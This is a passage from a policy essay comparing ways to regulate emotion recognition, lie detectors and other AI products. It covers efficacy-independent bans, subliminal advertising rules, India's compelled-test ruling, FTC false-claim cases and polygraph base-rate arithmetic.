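Castro attributes the technology's errors to the complexity of emotions rather than to a shortcoming of the technology. He notes that a smile may express joy or veiled scepticism. This explanation helps his opponents more than he acknowledges, because an applicant whom the software misreads is no better off for it, and better engineering may not fix errors that arise from the complexity of emotions. Castro proposes that government laboratories test the products, which would at least show how often they err.

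### Criticism that advertises the product

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and warns of dangers based on them. Sharma argues that such warnings lead to rules aimed at an imaginary product while the real one continues to hurt people, and that they help the seller by repeating the claim that the product works.

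Sharma's example is Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried that emotion recognition would let governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That worry might lead to a ban on police using the software at protests, but employers could still use it to reject applicants, and they would have heard a senator treat it as highly accurate. Sharma calls Merkley's fear a "wishful worry" and contrasts it with the "actual agonies" of people whom faulty systems already misjudge. Sharma considers the European campaign against emotion recognition a better model. Early drafts of the AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners turned attention to the harms of products already in use.

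Vinsel has also criticised how researchers choose their subjects. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of a piece he wrote in 2024, scholars who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study whichever new invention is attracting the most hype, even if few people use it yet. Prégent's work is open to this criticism because she deliberately sets aside the failures of current systems.

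She can reply that she never accepts the sellers' claims. She can say "If this worked, it would do harm" without claiming that it works, whereas Merkley's warning assumed that it did. The distinction is sound, but headlines can easily omit it, and a seller can quote a philosopher's scenario as easily as a senator's warning. Sharma's prediction that such warnings speed up sales is plausible, though Sharma does not measure the effect.

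Whether warnings distract from present harm depends largely on the rule the critic proposes. A ban on emotion recognition only at protests leaves job applicants exposed, but a rule against using emotion readings in any disciplinary decision would protect workers from inaccurate readings now and accurate ones later. Most of Prégent's proposals are of this broader kind. Lawmakers also cannot always wait for harm to become visible, because the Collingridge dilemma applies to hyped technologies too, and some of them eventually work.

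### Cambridge Analytica

Critics of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, feared that it could do what it claimed. It was the main brand of the British group SCL, which claimed in its marketing to hold "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". Cambridge Analytica used predictions of voters' personalities to help campaigns choose whom to target with advertisements. If the company could really steer voters by their personalities, it was both a threat to democracy and valuable to candidates.

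Some of the data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 Facebook users took a personality quiz in his app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the app had gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used people's "likes" to predict their personality traits, and his company sold the predictions to SCL. These predictions were matched by name, date of birth and location to files on about 30 million American voters. SCL's software then scored the voters on traits such as partisanship and grouped similar people as possible targets for political advertising.

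The ICO (2020) sent Parliament its final account of the affair that October. Its investigators had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct the company's methods. They concluded that the figure of 5,000 data points may have been exaggerated. One of the larger consumer files held about 3,000 points on each of 100 million people, while the personality inventories held 10 points on each of 30 million.

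The investigators found little unusual in the technology. SCL relied mainly on free, widely used software libraries and tested standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged their accuracy on anyone else "likely much lower". Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their leaders were telling the public. The ICO also found that Kogan's data could not have been used in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, because the data he shared with the company concerned American voters.

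These findings undermine the company's claim to special powers, but they do not show that its advertising had no effect. The ICO examined how the company handled data, and could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, had been used in a particular part of a campaign. It did not measure whether the advertising changed anyone's vote. Later experiments on AI persuasion have tried to measure changes in people's opinions. In *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had requested the findings complained that the letter was too narrow. For example, it left out a recent Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting.

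Fears about manipulation may have been inflated, but personal data was misused, and the ICO acted on that. In 2018 it announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum, for failing to protect people's information and failing to be open about how others harvested it. It also sent warning letters to 11 political parties and required them to agree to audits. Facebook appealed but later settled and paid the fine in full. SCL Elections, part of the same group as Cambridge Analytica, was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO enforcement notice, and its director, Alexander Nix, was disqualified from running companies for seven years.

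By 2020 the ICO had audited 14 organisations, including the main parties, credit reference agencies and data brokers, and was finishing new guidance for political parties on using personal data. None of these measures limited how persuasive a campaign could be. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, welcomed digital campaigning as a way to reach more voters, provided that people could trust how campaigns used their data. Facebook had a duty to protect its users' data whether or not anyone could use it to change a vote.

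## The case for rules that apply whether or not the technology works

Facebook's duty to protect data resembles the duty not to read other people's letters. A landlord who steams open a tenant's letter does wrong even if he cannot read the language it is written in. Under the efficacy-independent rationale, some uses of technology are likewise wrong even if the technology does not work. Defenders of this rationale object that the user means to deceive people or get around their reasoning, that the technique intrudes on thought, or that one side has too much power for the other to refuse. A lawmaker who accepts one of these grounds can ignore the technology's error rate, but she has to win a moral argument that she could avoid under the invalidity rationale.

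### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary called a press conference about an experiment in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said that for six weeks he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. The flashes were too brief to read, but he reported that popcorn sales rose by 58% and soda sales by 18%.

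*Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990) describes the outrage that followed. The *Saturday Review* said the subconscious mind should not be "smudged, sullied or twisted" to sell popcorn. *Time* reported that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, assured an angry congressman that the agency was investigating. Vicary said that he would welcome reasonable regulation and that the messages reached only psychologically receptive viewers, according to *Broadcasting Telecasting* (1957). Members of Congress introduced three bills in 1958 and 1959 to restrict the technique, but none got out of committee.

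The evidence was soon discredited. The BBC broadcast a hidden four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived the message and 20 got it right, according to Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s. In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data "to be meaningful", according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*. Scientific American goes further and reports that he admitted faking the study. Later researchers found some subliminal effects, but only under certain circumstances.

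The FCC issued its formal notice more than a decade after Vicary's admission. Around Christmas 1973, several television stations showed an advertisement for the toy Husker-Du with the words "GET IT" hidden in it. After complaints, the FCC announced on 24 January 1974 that broadcasts using subliminal techniques were contrary to the public interest. It wrote that "whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

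The FCC has kept to this reasoning. In its 2019 manual for the public, it again objected to subliminal material "regardless of whether it is effective", because its makers design it to deceive. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.73.4250 Subliminal perception* still listed the 1974 notice in January 2025. The notice is a policy and not a specific rule, as the FCC has explained to complainants. The agency relies on each station's general duty to serve the public interest, and can propose a fine if someone proves that a station broadcast subliminal messages.

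In *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era*, Valcke, Clifford and Dessers cite Article 9 of the EU's 2010 directive on audiovisual media, which explicitly bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. The ban applies without proof that a technique influenced a viewer, whereas the AI Act's later ban on manipulative techniques also requires actual or likely harm.

This history is the reverse of what the danger rationale predicts. Congress passed nothing while its members feared that subliminal advertising worked, and the FCC condemned it after the evidence for it had been discredited. The policy then stayed the same when researchers found limited effects, as a rule based on intent should. But it may also have lasted because few people had any reason to fight it, since broadcasters lose little when a regulator forbids a technique that probably doesn't increase sales.

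American agencies also differ on why they object to subliminal messages. The Federal Trade Commission advises businesses that it would be deceptive to hide subliminal messages "that could affect consumer behavior", and adds that most experts think such messages have no effect. Under that wording, a message that could not affect anyone might be acceptable.

Even the FCC did not treat the technique as wrong in all circumstances. According to Time, it once made an emergency exception for a Midwestern station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita. Schiller recounts that a Wichita station used a hidden message to urge a murderer to "CONTACT THE CHIEF", without success. The exception makes sense only if the FCC thought that the message might work and that catching a murderer could outweigh the deception. Evidence about whether the technique worked was therefore relevant to the exception, although the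 rule applied either way.

### Hidden messages and ordinary persuasion

A hidden message is deceptive because viewers do not know it is there, so they cannot weigh it or look away. A Nevada court relied on this reasoning in *Vance v. Judas Priest* (1989). Two families claimed that the words "do it", hidden in a song by a heavy metal band, had caused one young man's suicide and another's attempt. The band argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered hidden lyrics. The judge disagreed, reasoning that free speech is protected so that people can exchange ideas and judge them, and that listeners cannot judge a command they do not know is there. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue, and to win damages the families still had to prove that the words caused the shootings. A regulator enforcing a ban based on intent would not have to prove that a hidden message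 caused harm.

Silverglate objects that all speech has subliminal elements, since tone of voice, posture and music affect listeners who do not notice them. Most advertising would also be wrong if every influence that avoids reasoning were wrong, since ordinary ads often work by association instead of argument. Schiller quotes the slogan "Ultra-Brite gives your mouth sex appeal", which viewers consciously hear, though they may not notice how it shapes their feelings about toothpaste.

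The FCC avoids this problem by objecting only to material designed to be perceived subconsciously. An investigator can often look for a hidden message in the recording without measuring its effect on anyone. This test is harder to apply when the message is visible and only the reason for showing it is hidden. Valcke and colleagues describe cameras at Piccadilly Lights, the advertising screens in central London, that estimated the age, sex and mood of people in the crowd to help optimise the advertisements. They doubt that existing consumer law can distinguish persuasion from manipulation in such cases.

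A rule against intentional deception also requires someone who intended to deceive. The toy company could blame one employee, but software trained to increase sales may develop a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. The rule would not cover that tactic unless the law also held companies responsible for tactics they failed to prevent.

### Compelled tests in India

In 2010 the Supreme Court of India considered whether the police could use three techniques on people without their consent. In narcoanalysis, an injection of sodium pentothal lowers a person's inhibitions and makes them talk freely. The other two were the polygraph and the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, which uses the brain's responses to judge whether a person recognises details of a crime. The authorities argued that the tests did no bodily harm, would only guide investigations, and were gentler than the violence some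 officers used in interrogations.

Chief Justice K.G. Balakrishnan, in *Smt. Selvi & Ros. Versus State of Karnataka*, seriously doubted that the tests were reliable. A suspect can deliberately distort polygraph results. People under sodium pentothal are suggestible and may say false things. The brain test can mislead if someone learned the details of the crime other than by taking part in it. Balakrishnan thought that such doubtful results conflicted with the requirement to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He also used these doubts to answer the argument that the tests could help find a ticking bomb, saying that they take time and skill to interpret and so might be of little use in an emergency.

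Balakrishnan's argument about mental privacy does not depend on these errors. Indian police may use reasonable force to take a blood sample, but he distinguished bodily privacy from "the privacy of one's mental processes". The state may not take away a person's choice to speak or stay silent, whether the answers would convict the person or clear them. In the judgment, he quoted an American ruling that coerced confessions are inadmissible even if other evidence proves them true.

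He did not fully separate the two arguments. He wrote that the right against self-incrimination exists to make statements reliable as well as voluntary, so a more accurate test would remove part of its justification. But the court made no exception for accurate tests. It held that nobody may be forced to take any of the three, in a criminal investigation or for any other purpose. The ruling also protected victims, although a government manual had approved of polygraph tests for people who reported sexual offences.

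### Freedom of thought

European scholars have made similar arguments against emotion recognition. In *Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind* (in press), Rinaldi (2027) bases an absolute ban on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of thought. Rinaldi argues that because involuntary feelings help form conscious beliefs, a state that extracts feelings interferes with thought at its source, and that no security interest can justify this. In *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, Bouchagiar (2026) proposes a right to "opacity", which would protect an inner sphere that the state may not enter, whatever technology makes possible. He would bar police from using AI to infer emotions and courts from admitting the results.

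These bans would apply however well the technology worked, but the argument for them may not hold if the technology works badly. Software that guesses at random reveals nothing about anyone's inner life, so it never enters the sphere that Bouchagiar wants to protect. He could answer that trying to enter is already wrong, as with the landlord and the letter. Without that answer, his argument is a form of the danger rationale in which the harm is too serious for any benefit to outweigh.

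This problem affects the Indian judgment less, because a drugged suspect has lost the choice to stay silent even if everything he says is false. A camera that scans faces in a crowd does not make anybody answer a question, so objections to it have to rely more on what it reveals.

### Power at work and at school

The power-imbalance argument is about the relationship between the tester and the person tested, not the device. An employer controls a worker's wages, and a school controls a pupil's marks and usually requires attendance. Refusing a test may have bad consequences for a worker or pupil, so agreeing to one is poor evidence that they are willing. People who cannot refuse, like the Canon workers who had to smile for a camera, have to comply whether or not the device is accurate. The EU limits emotion recognition in both workplaces and schools.

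Balakrishnan similarly held that anyone whom officials force to take the tests in a laboratory or hospital is effectively in custody, even without an overbearing police presence. According to IAS Gyan's *Involuntary narco tests an intrusion into a person's mental privacy*, the court also feared the consequences could be devastating for people from "weaker sections of society" who could not afford legal advice.

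Unequal power cannot be the whole objection, however. A bus company may require its drivers to take an eye test, and a driver who refuses may lose the job, but few people would call the test wrong, partly because it works and is relevant to driving. Anyone who wants to ban the polygraph at work but allow the eye test, without appealing to accuracy, needs another difference between them. The most plausible one is that the polygraph is meant to reveal what a person is thinking. Unequal power explains why the worker's agreement does not excuse this intrusion, but it does not explain why the intrusion is wrong.

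### If nothing happens, who is harmed?

Suppose a cinema flashes "Eat popcorn" and the message has no effect on the audience, who buy no more than usual. Silverglate objects to restricting speech on the basis of effects that may be impossible to prove, and that objection would apply here.

Defenders of the ban can point out that the law also punishes failed attempts. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses is still guilty of a serious crime. But a main reason to stop him is that he may aim better next time. If a technique can never work, as with sticking pins in a doll, repeating it will be just as harmless. The comparison is strongest where the technique might work one day, or where the person trying it might turn to something more effective. It also supports punishing the person more clearly than it supports banning the technique.

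Intimidation is a harm even when a device does not work. A suspect may confess because he believes the polygraph will expose him, and Balakrishnan noted that investigators could confront someone with test results to draw out further statements. But this harm depends on the suspect's belief, so it would shrink if everyone knew that the machine was unreliable. It also depends on people knowing about the device, and viewers who never learn about a hidden message are not intimidated by it. This reply therefore supports a ban on compelled polygraph tests better than a ban on subliminal advertising.

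The remaining reply is that the advertiser insults the audience by treating them as something to operate rather than as people to persuade. This reply answers the objection most directly because it holds even if the technology has no effect and no viewer is frightened. But the law permits many insults, including advertisements that openly treat viewers as fools, so defenders of a ban have to explain why it should prohibit this one.

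A ban based only on insult is easiest to justify when the people it restricts lose little. If hidden messages do nothing, advertisers lose nothing by giving them up, so the objection that the messages don't work also weakens the case for allowing them. Artists may have more to lose. Warner Brothers acknowledged using subliminal death masks in a dream sequence in *The Exorcist*, and Silverglate fears that a vague law would discourage such work. The EU directive's ban on subliminal techniques largely avoids this problem because it covers only commercial communications.

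### People who agree

Consent removes much of what is wrong with these techniques. Schiller describes a company that sold stores a device for mixing "I AM HONEST. I WILL NOT STEAL" into background music, too quietly for shoppers to hear consciously. The shoppers had not agreed to this. Weight-control clinics also used subliminal messages, but a patient who asks for one knows it is there and wants it to work, so the clinic does not deceive her.

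Innocent suspects may likewise want a lie detector test to clear their names. The Indian court allowed voluntary tests if a magistrate records the person's consent, a lawyer is available, and an independent body such as a hospital carries out the test. The results cannot serve as evidence by themselves, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. But the police may use other evidence that the results help them find. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was stricter in 1954, rejecting the polygraph on dignity grounds even for a defendant who agreed to it.

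The stricter rule protects people who would rather not take the test. Once innocent suspects can volunteer, the police may grow suspicious of anyone who doesn't, and each new volunteer makes refusal look worse. But the rule protects them by denying a willing person a test he believes will help him, in the name of his own dignity.

Consent also makes performance matter again, because people can agree only to what they understand. If a suspect volunteers for a polygraph because he thinks it never mistakes an honest person for a liar, he has not agreed to the test he will actually take. His consent counts for little unless someone first tells him how often the polygraph is wrong.

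## The case for testing claims instead of restricting the technology

Supporters of claim testing think the law should make sellers tell the truth about their products and then let buyers decide. An employer that buys a lie detector and a suspect who volunteers for the test both need to know how often the machine is wrong. Under this approach, a legislature does not have to settle whether emotion recognition is pseudoscience or a threat to privacy, because a regulator can ask the seller for evidence of the claims it has already made.

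A regulator can ask for evidence of a product's claims before or after it goes on sale. American regulators ask before sale for new drugs and after sale for most other goods, including most AI.

### Policing claims after sale

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the seller believed it. The FTC also requires sellers to have evidence for a claim before they make it. It set out this rule in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer product advertised as numbing the nerves in sunburned skin. According to the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the agency warned that a claim made without a "reasonable basis" would break the law even if it was true. Customers assume that a seller has checked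 its claims, so an unchecked claim misleads them even if it turns out to be right.

How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors from the Pfizer case: the type of claim, the type of product, the benefits of a true claim, the consequences of a false one, how easily the seller could get evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. A weapons scanner for schools therefore needs better evidence than a phone game that guesses the player's mood. If an advertisement implies a particular kind of support, such as a laboratory test, the FTC's policy statement on substantiation requires the seller to have it.

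### Three AI products

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to more than 800 American schools as a better alternative to metal detectors. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

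Evolv had also advertised a favourable report by a "fully independent" sports security centre. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarised the allegation that Evolv had helped design the centre's experiment and remove negative findings from its report. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, became the agency's chairman in 2025.

In a settlement announced in November 2024, Evolv agreed not to misrepresent what its scanners can do and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but those schools could not recover what they had already paid. As Ferguson explained, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision behind the lawsuit allows orders about present and future conduct, but not compensation for past conduct. His colleague Holyoak (2024) supported the case but opposed even the right to cancel.

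IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market. It had submitted the software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests such programs and publishes the results. The FTC cited those results in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the software was not among the 100 best at recognising when two photographs showed the same person. IntelliVision also said that it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

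People disagree about what "bias" means, as Ferguson's concurring statement on IntelliVision (2024) acknowledged. Some take it to mean unequal error rates, others discriminatory intent by the developers. IntelliVision had not said which it meant, so Ferguson thought it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Under the settlement, the company may claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it has reliable tests to support the claim.

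Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It claimed more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text", according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing effectively, and that independent testing on general text found it was right 53% of the time. Under the settlement, Workado may not advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years.

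All three companies settled, so none of these allegations went to trial.

### The order that the FTC withdrew

Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) reported that the FTC issued its final order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The FTC finalized its order against Workado that August, under Chairman Ferguson. By then the Trump administration had told the agency to review all its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the first order set aside in that review was one from 2024 against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

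That order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews, because users could produce fake ones in bulk. In its December 2025 *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC objected that the complaint had not identified any false review that anyone had used. It quoted Ferguson's earlier argument, in dissent, that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

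The complaint against Rytr was a form of the danger rationale. It was about what people might do with a tool that wrote convincing reviews, and nobody had accused the product of failing. The FTC abandoned that theory and, in the same document, promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

### Proof before sale

False claims can do a lot of damage before the FTC acts. IntelliVision advertised its software as free of bias for about five years, and Evolv's scanners were already in hundreds of schools when the agency took action. Drug regulation avoids this delay by requiring proof before a drug is sold. Since 1938, American manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to show that it works. The evidence must come from adequate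 and well-controlled studies, such as trials that compare patients taking the drug with similar patients who are not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug for particular conditions, and the manufacturer may promote it only for those.

The two systems differ most when nobody knows whether a product works. An unproven drug can't be sold, but an unproven emotion detector can be, as long as the seller claims no more than the evidence supports.

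In 2007 the law professor Henry Greely and the neuroethicist Judy Illes proposed regulating new lie detectors like drugs. Companies were preparing to sell tests based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, Greely and Illes found the supporting experiments small and artificial. Researchers typically told volunteers to lie about something trivial, such as which playing card they held, and a suspect facing prison may react differently. Greely and Illes wanted to ban every use except research until the developer had proved to a regulator that the method was safe and effective, and the evidence had passed peer review.

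Banning each device only until it passes a test of its claims would at first have much the same effect as banning the technology because it does not work, since both would keep unproven devices away from employers and courts. But any device that passed could then be used. Congress did not include a provision like this when it restricted lie detectors in 1988.

The drug model is harder to apply to AI that does many different jobs, such as a chatbot, than to a lie detector, whose job is clear. A drug trial can measure an agreed outcome, such as whether patients recover. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, note that experts have not agreed on standards for qualities such as trustworthiness in AI. They also consider it difficult to define licensing standards that do not depend on the application, and ask whether licensing would protect established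 companies from competition.

### Public benchmark tests

A government can also test products without making the test a condition of sale. Castro, who opposes a ban on emotion recognition, proposes that laboratories such as NIST assess the technology or hold open competitions, to give sellers a reason to share their results. Buyers could then compare products without relying on advertisements.

Facial recognition already has tests of this kind. NIST assesses accuracy by counting false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Such tests help consumer regulators. In the IntelliVision case, the FTC could compare the company's advertising with public test results and did not have to build its own laboratory.

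Emotion recognition would be harder to test, because nobody can establish what someone in a photograph was feeling as firmly as who they are. NIST might compare the software's answers with the subjects' own reports or with onlookers' opinions, and a product could do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Even the comparison with onlookers would expose products that could not match an ordinary observer, which would be useful for employers to know before buying one.

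### Rules that keep up with the product

Claim testing is attractive mainly because nobody has to rewrite the rule when the technology improves. If Workado builds a detector that really is right 98% of the time, it can advertise that figure as soon as it has the evidence.

The rule also adjusts when performance gets worse. Workado needs evidence that supports its claim when it makes the claim, so a test on the output of today's chatbots may not support the same advertisement once newer chatbots write differently. This matters for any product whose opponents adapt, such as software that detects faked photographs or hidden weapons. Approval before sale is less flexible, because a regulator has to notice the decline and reopen its decision.

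Testing claims also lets companies sell tools that work for only some purposes. If Workado's tool is good at judging academic essays, the company can sell it for that use without claiming that it works on blogs. A ban on AI detectors would take the tool away from a university that had some use for it.

### When the claim is true

A false claim about a technology can later become true, and the capability it describes can be harmful. Cox Media Group told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices and choose matching advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a significant markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final that August.

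The money will compensate Cox's business customers. If the service had worked, those customers would have received what they paid for, while devices eavesdropped on people in their homes. The FTC added that collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law, but this objection to a working product concerned the people overheard, not the accuracy of what Cox told its customers. Similarly, Cambridge Analytica would have had little to fear from a test of its claims if its methods had been as powerful as it said.

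Official approval may even make a harmful product more acceptable. If a regulator certified a lie detector as 95% accurate, an employer could show the certificate to any worker who objected. Testing is one of the tools of risk regulation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski criticises risk regulation for trying to fix a technology so that people can use it, instead of asking whether they should use it at all. She adds that this approach can disguise policy decisions as technical ones.

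Defenders of claim testing can reply that proving a product works need not entitle anyone to use it as they like. Morphine relieves pain, but the law still controls who may have it. Even if a lie detector passed its test, Congress could continue to forbid employers to use it. This is a good answer to the worry about certificates, but it relies on combining claim testing with restrictions on use, which supporters of claim testing usually want it to replace.

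### People who are not customers

Accurate information helps most when the buyer suffers from the product's mistakes. An employer might buy an emotion detector knowing its error rate, because the errors mainly harm the applicants it rejects. Evolv's customers learned of the FTC's allegations, but NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reported that customer loyalty remained strong. The schools may have been right that the scanners were worth having, but the students who walk through them cannot cancel the contract.

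The FTC can sometimes protect such people through its power over unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years after alleging that the company had failed to prevent harm to shoppers. The ban restricted the use of a technology regardless of what its seller had claimed.

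Government users are even harder to reach, as Sedenberg and Chuang observed of emotion recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to facial recognition errors as of March 2026. The FTC can act against a company that misleads a police force, as it acted against one that sold to school systems. It cannot use that power against officers who understand the software's limits and make the arrest anyway, so protecting the people they arrest requires a rule for the police.

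### Implied claims

Sellers could avoid a rule against false claims by claiming very little. A company might say only that its software detects smiles and leave employers to conclude that it detects happiness. The FTC addresses this by holding sellers responsible for what an advertisement implies as well as what it states.

Regulators who test claims can define a claim very broadly. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which AI developers would probably be deceiving users if they "steer" a model's output towards objectives those users do not expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that this could include changes companies make to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. According to Keith Fentonmiller in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible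 because companies market their models as helpful. He objects that the proposal does not identify one deceived consumer, and that choosing what a model will say is editing, which the US Constitution protects.

Whatever its constitutional merits, the proposal would remove much of what keeps claim testing limited in scope. A laboratory can check the claim that a model is "98 percent accurate". But if calling a model "helpful" also promises maximum accuracy, almost any design decision could contradict that promise, and the regulator would have to judge the product itself.

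### Tests that are easier than the job

Sellers can also choose an easy test. A trial on academic essays might have made Workado's tool look excellent, and Evolv allegedly helped design the experiment that it advertised as independent. Regulators can require a test that matches the claim, so that a company promising to find AI-written blog posts has to test its tool on blog posts. But the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for reliable evidence of AI performance were still developing.

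Testing a tool on the task it will be used for is much harder for lie detection than for blog posts. Researchers cannot ethically threaten volunteers with prison to see how they react when they lie. An honest developer must either extrapolate from volunteers with little at stake or study real suspects, whose guilt may never be known for certain.

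## What counts as working: accuracy, validity and rare cases

The National Research Council had to rely on studies of both volunteers and real suspects when it reviewed the polygraph in 2003. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", but that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen their employees. Supporters and opponents can both quote this review, because "works" has several meanings. A lie detector may do better than chance. It may be accurate enough for a particular job. It may measure lying itself rather than something that often accompanies it, such as fear. Or it may be useful for another reason, as when a suspect confesses because he thinks the machine has caught him. A device can work in one sense and fail in the others, so two people may accept the same evidence and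 still disagree about whether it works.

### How accurate the polygraph is

The council found 52 sets of laboratory results good enough to analyse, covering 3,099 examinations. In a typical experiment some volunteers committed a mock crime, and an examiner tried to tell who was lying about it. For each set the council calculated an accuracy index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect accuracy would score 1. The median was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

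The index is not the percentage of people the examiner judges correctly, which also depends on how suspicious a chart must look before the examiner calls it a lie and on how many of the people tested are lying. Results also varied widely around the median. When examiners wrongly accused about 10% of honest volunteers, they caught between 43% and 100% of the liars, depending on the study. Newer studies did not show better accuracy than older ones.

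Seven studies of real cases had a slightly higher median, 0.89, but the National Research Council believed that the polygraph's true accuracy in the field was probably lower. One reason is that researchers often rely on confessions to establish guilt. A guilty suspect who fails the test may face more questioning and confess, while one who passes may go home and never appear in a study, so the research misses some of the polygraph's failures. Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand, so they may be judging the evidence as well as the chart.

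The council found no good evidence for polygraph examiners' claim that laboratory studies understate the test's accuracy. Examiners argue that real suspects are easier to read because they have more to fear than volunteers, but fear could also make honest suspects react like liars. The council could not say how far the published figures overstate accuracy.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council worked through an example in which a government gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected from any polygraph used in the field. The examiner can set a strict standard that catches most of the spies, or a lenient one that spares most of the loyal employees.

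| Standard | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

Under the strict standard, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of the loyal employees. Since almost everyone is loyal, that 16% comes to 1,598 people, so only one in 200 of all the people it flags is a spy.

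A short formula shows why. Let *s* be the share of liars whom the test catches and *f* the false positive rate. Then

odds that a person who fails is lying = odds before the test × *s* / *f*

Here *s* / *f* is 0.80 / 0.16, or 5, so failing the test raises the odds that an employee is a spy fivefold, from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 200. For spies to make up half of the employees who fail, a test that still caught eight spies could flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.08%.

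Under the lenient standard, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The test still classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure, even though an official who declared everyone loyal without testing anybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that the base rate, the share of people tested who are lying, is 20%, as it might be if the police questioned five people about a theft that one of them had committed. Among 10,000 suspects there would be 2,000 liars, and the strict standard would catch 1,600 of them. It would also flag 1,280 of the 8,000 honest suspects. About 56% of the suspects who failed would be lying, compared with 0.5% of the employees who failed, although the machine and the examiner are just as good in both cases.

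This supports the distinction that the Senate committee drew in 1988 between screening tests and tests about a specific incident. A second reason for the distinction is that the polygraph is probably less accurate in screening. An examiner who has no incident to ask about must use broad questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed secrets to the wrong person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the true answer.

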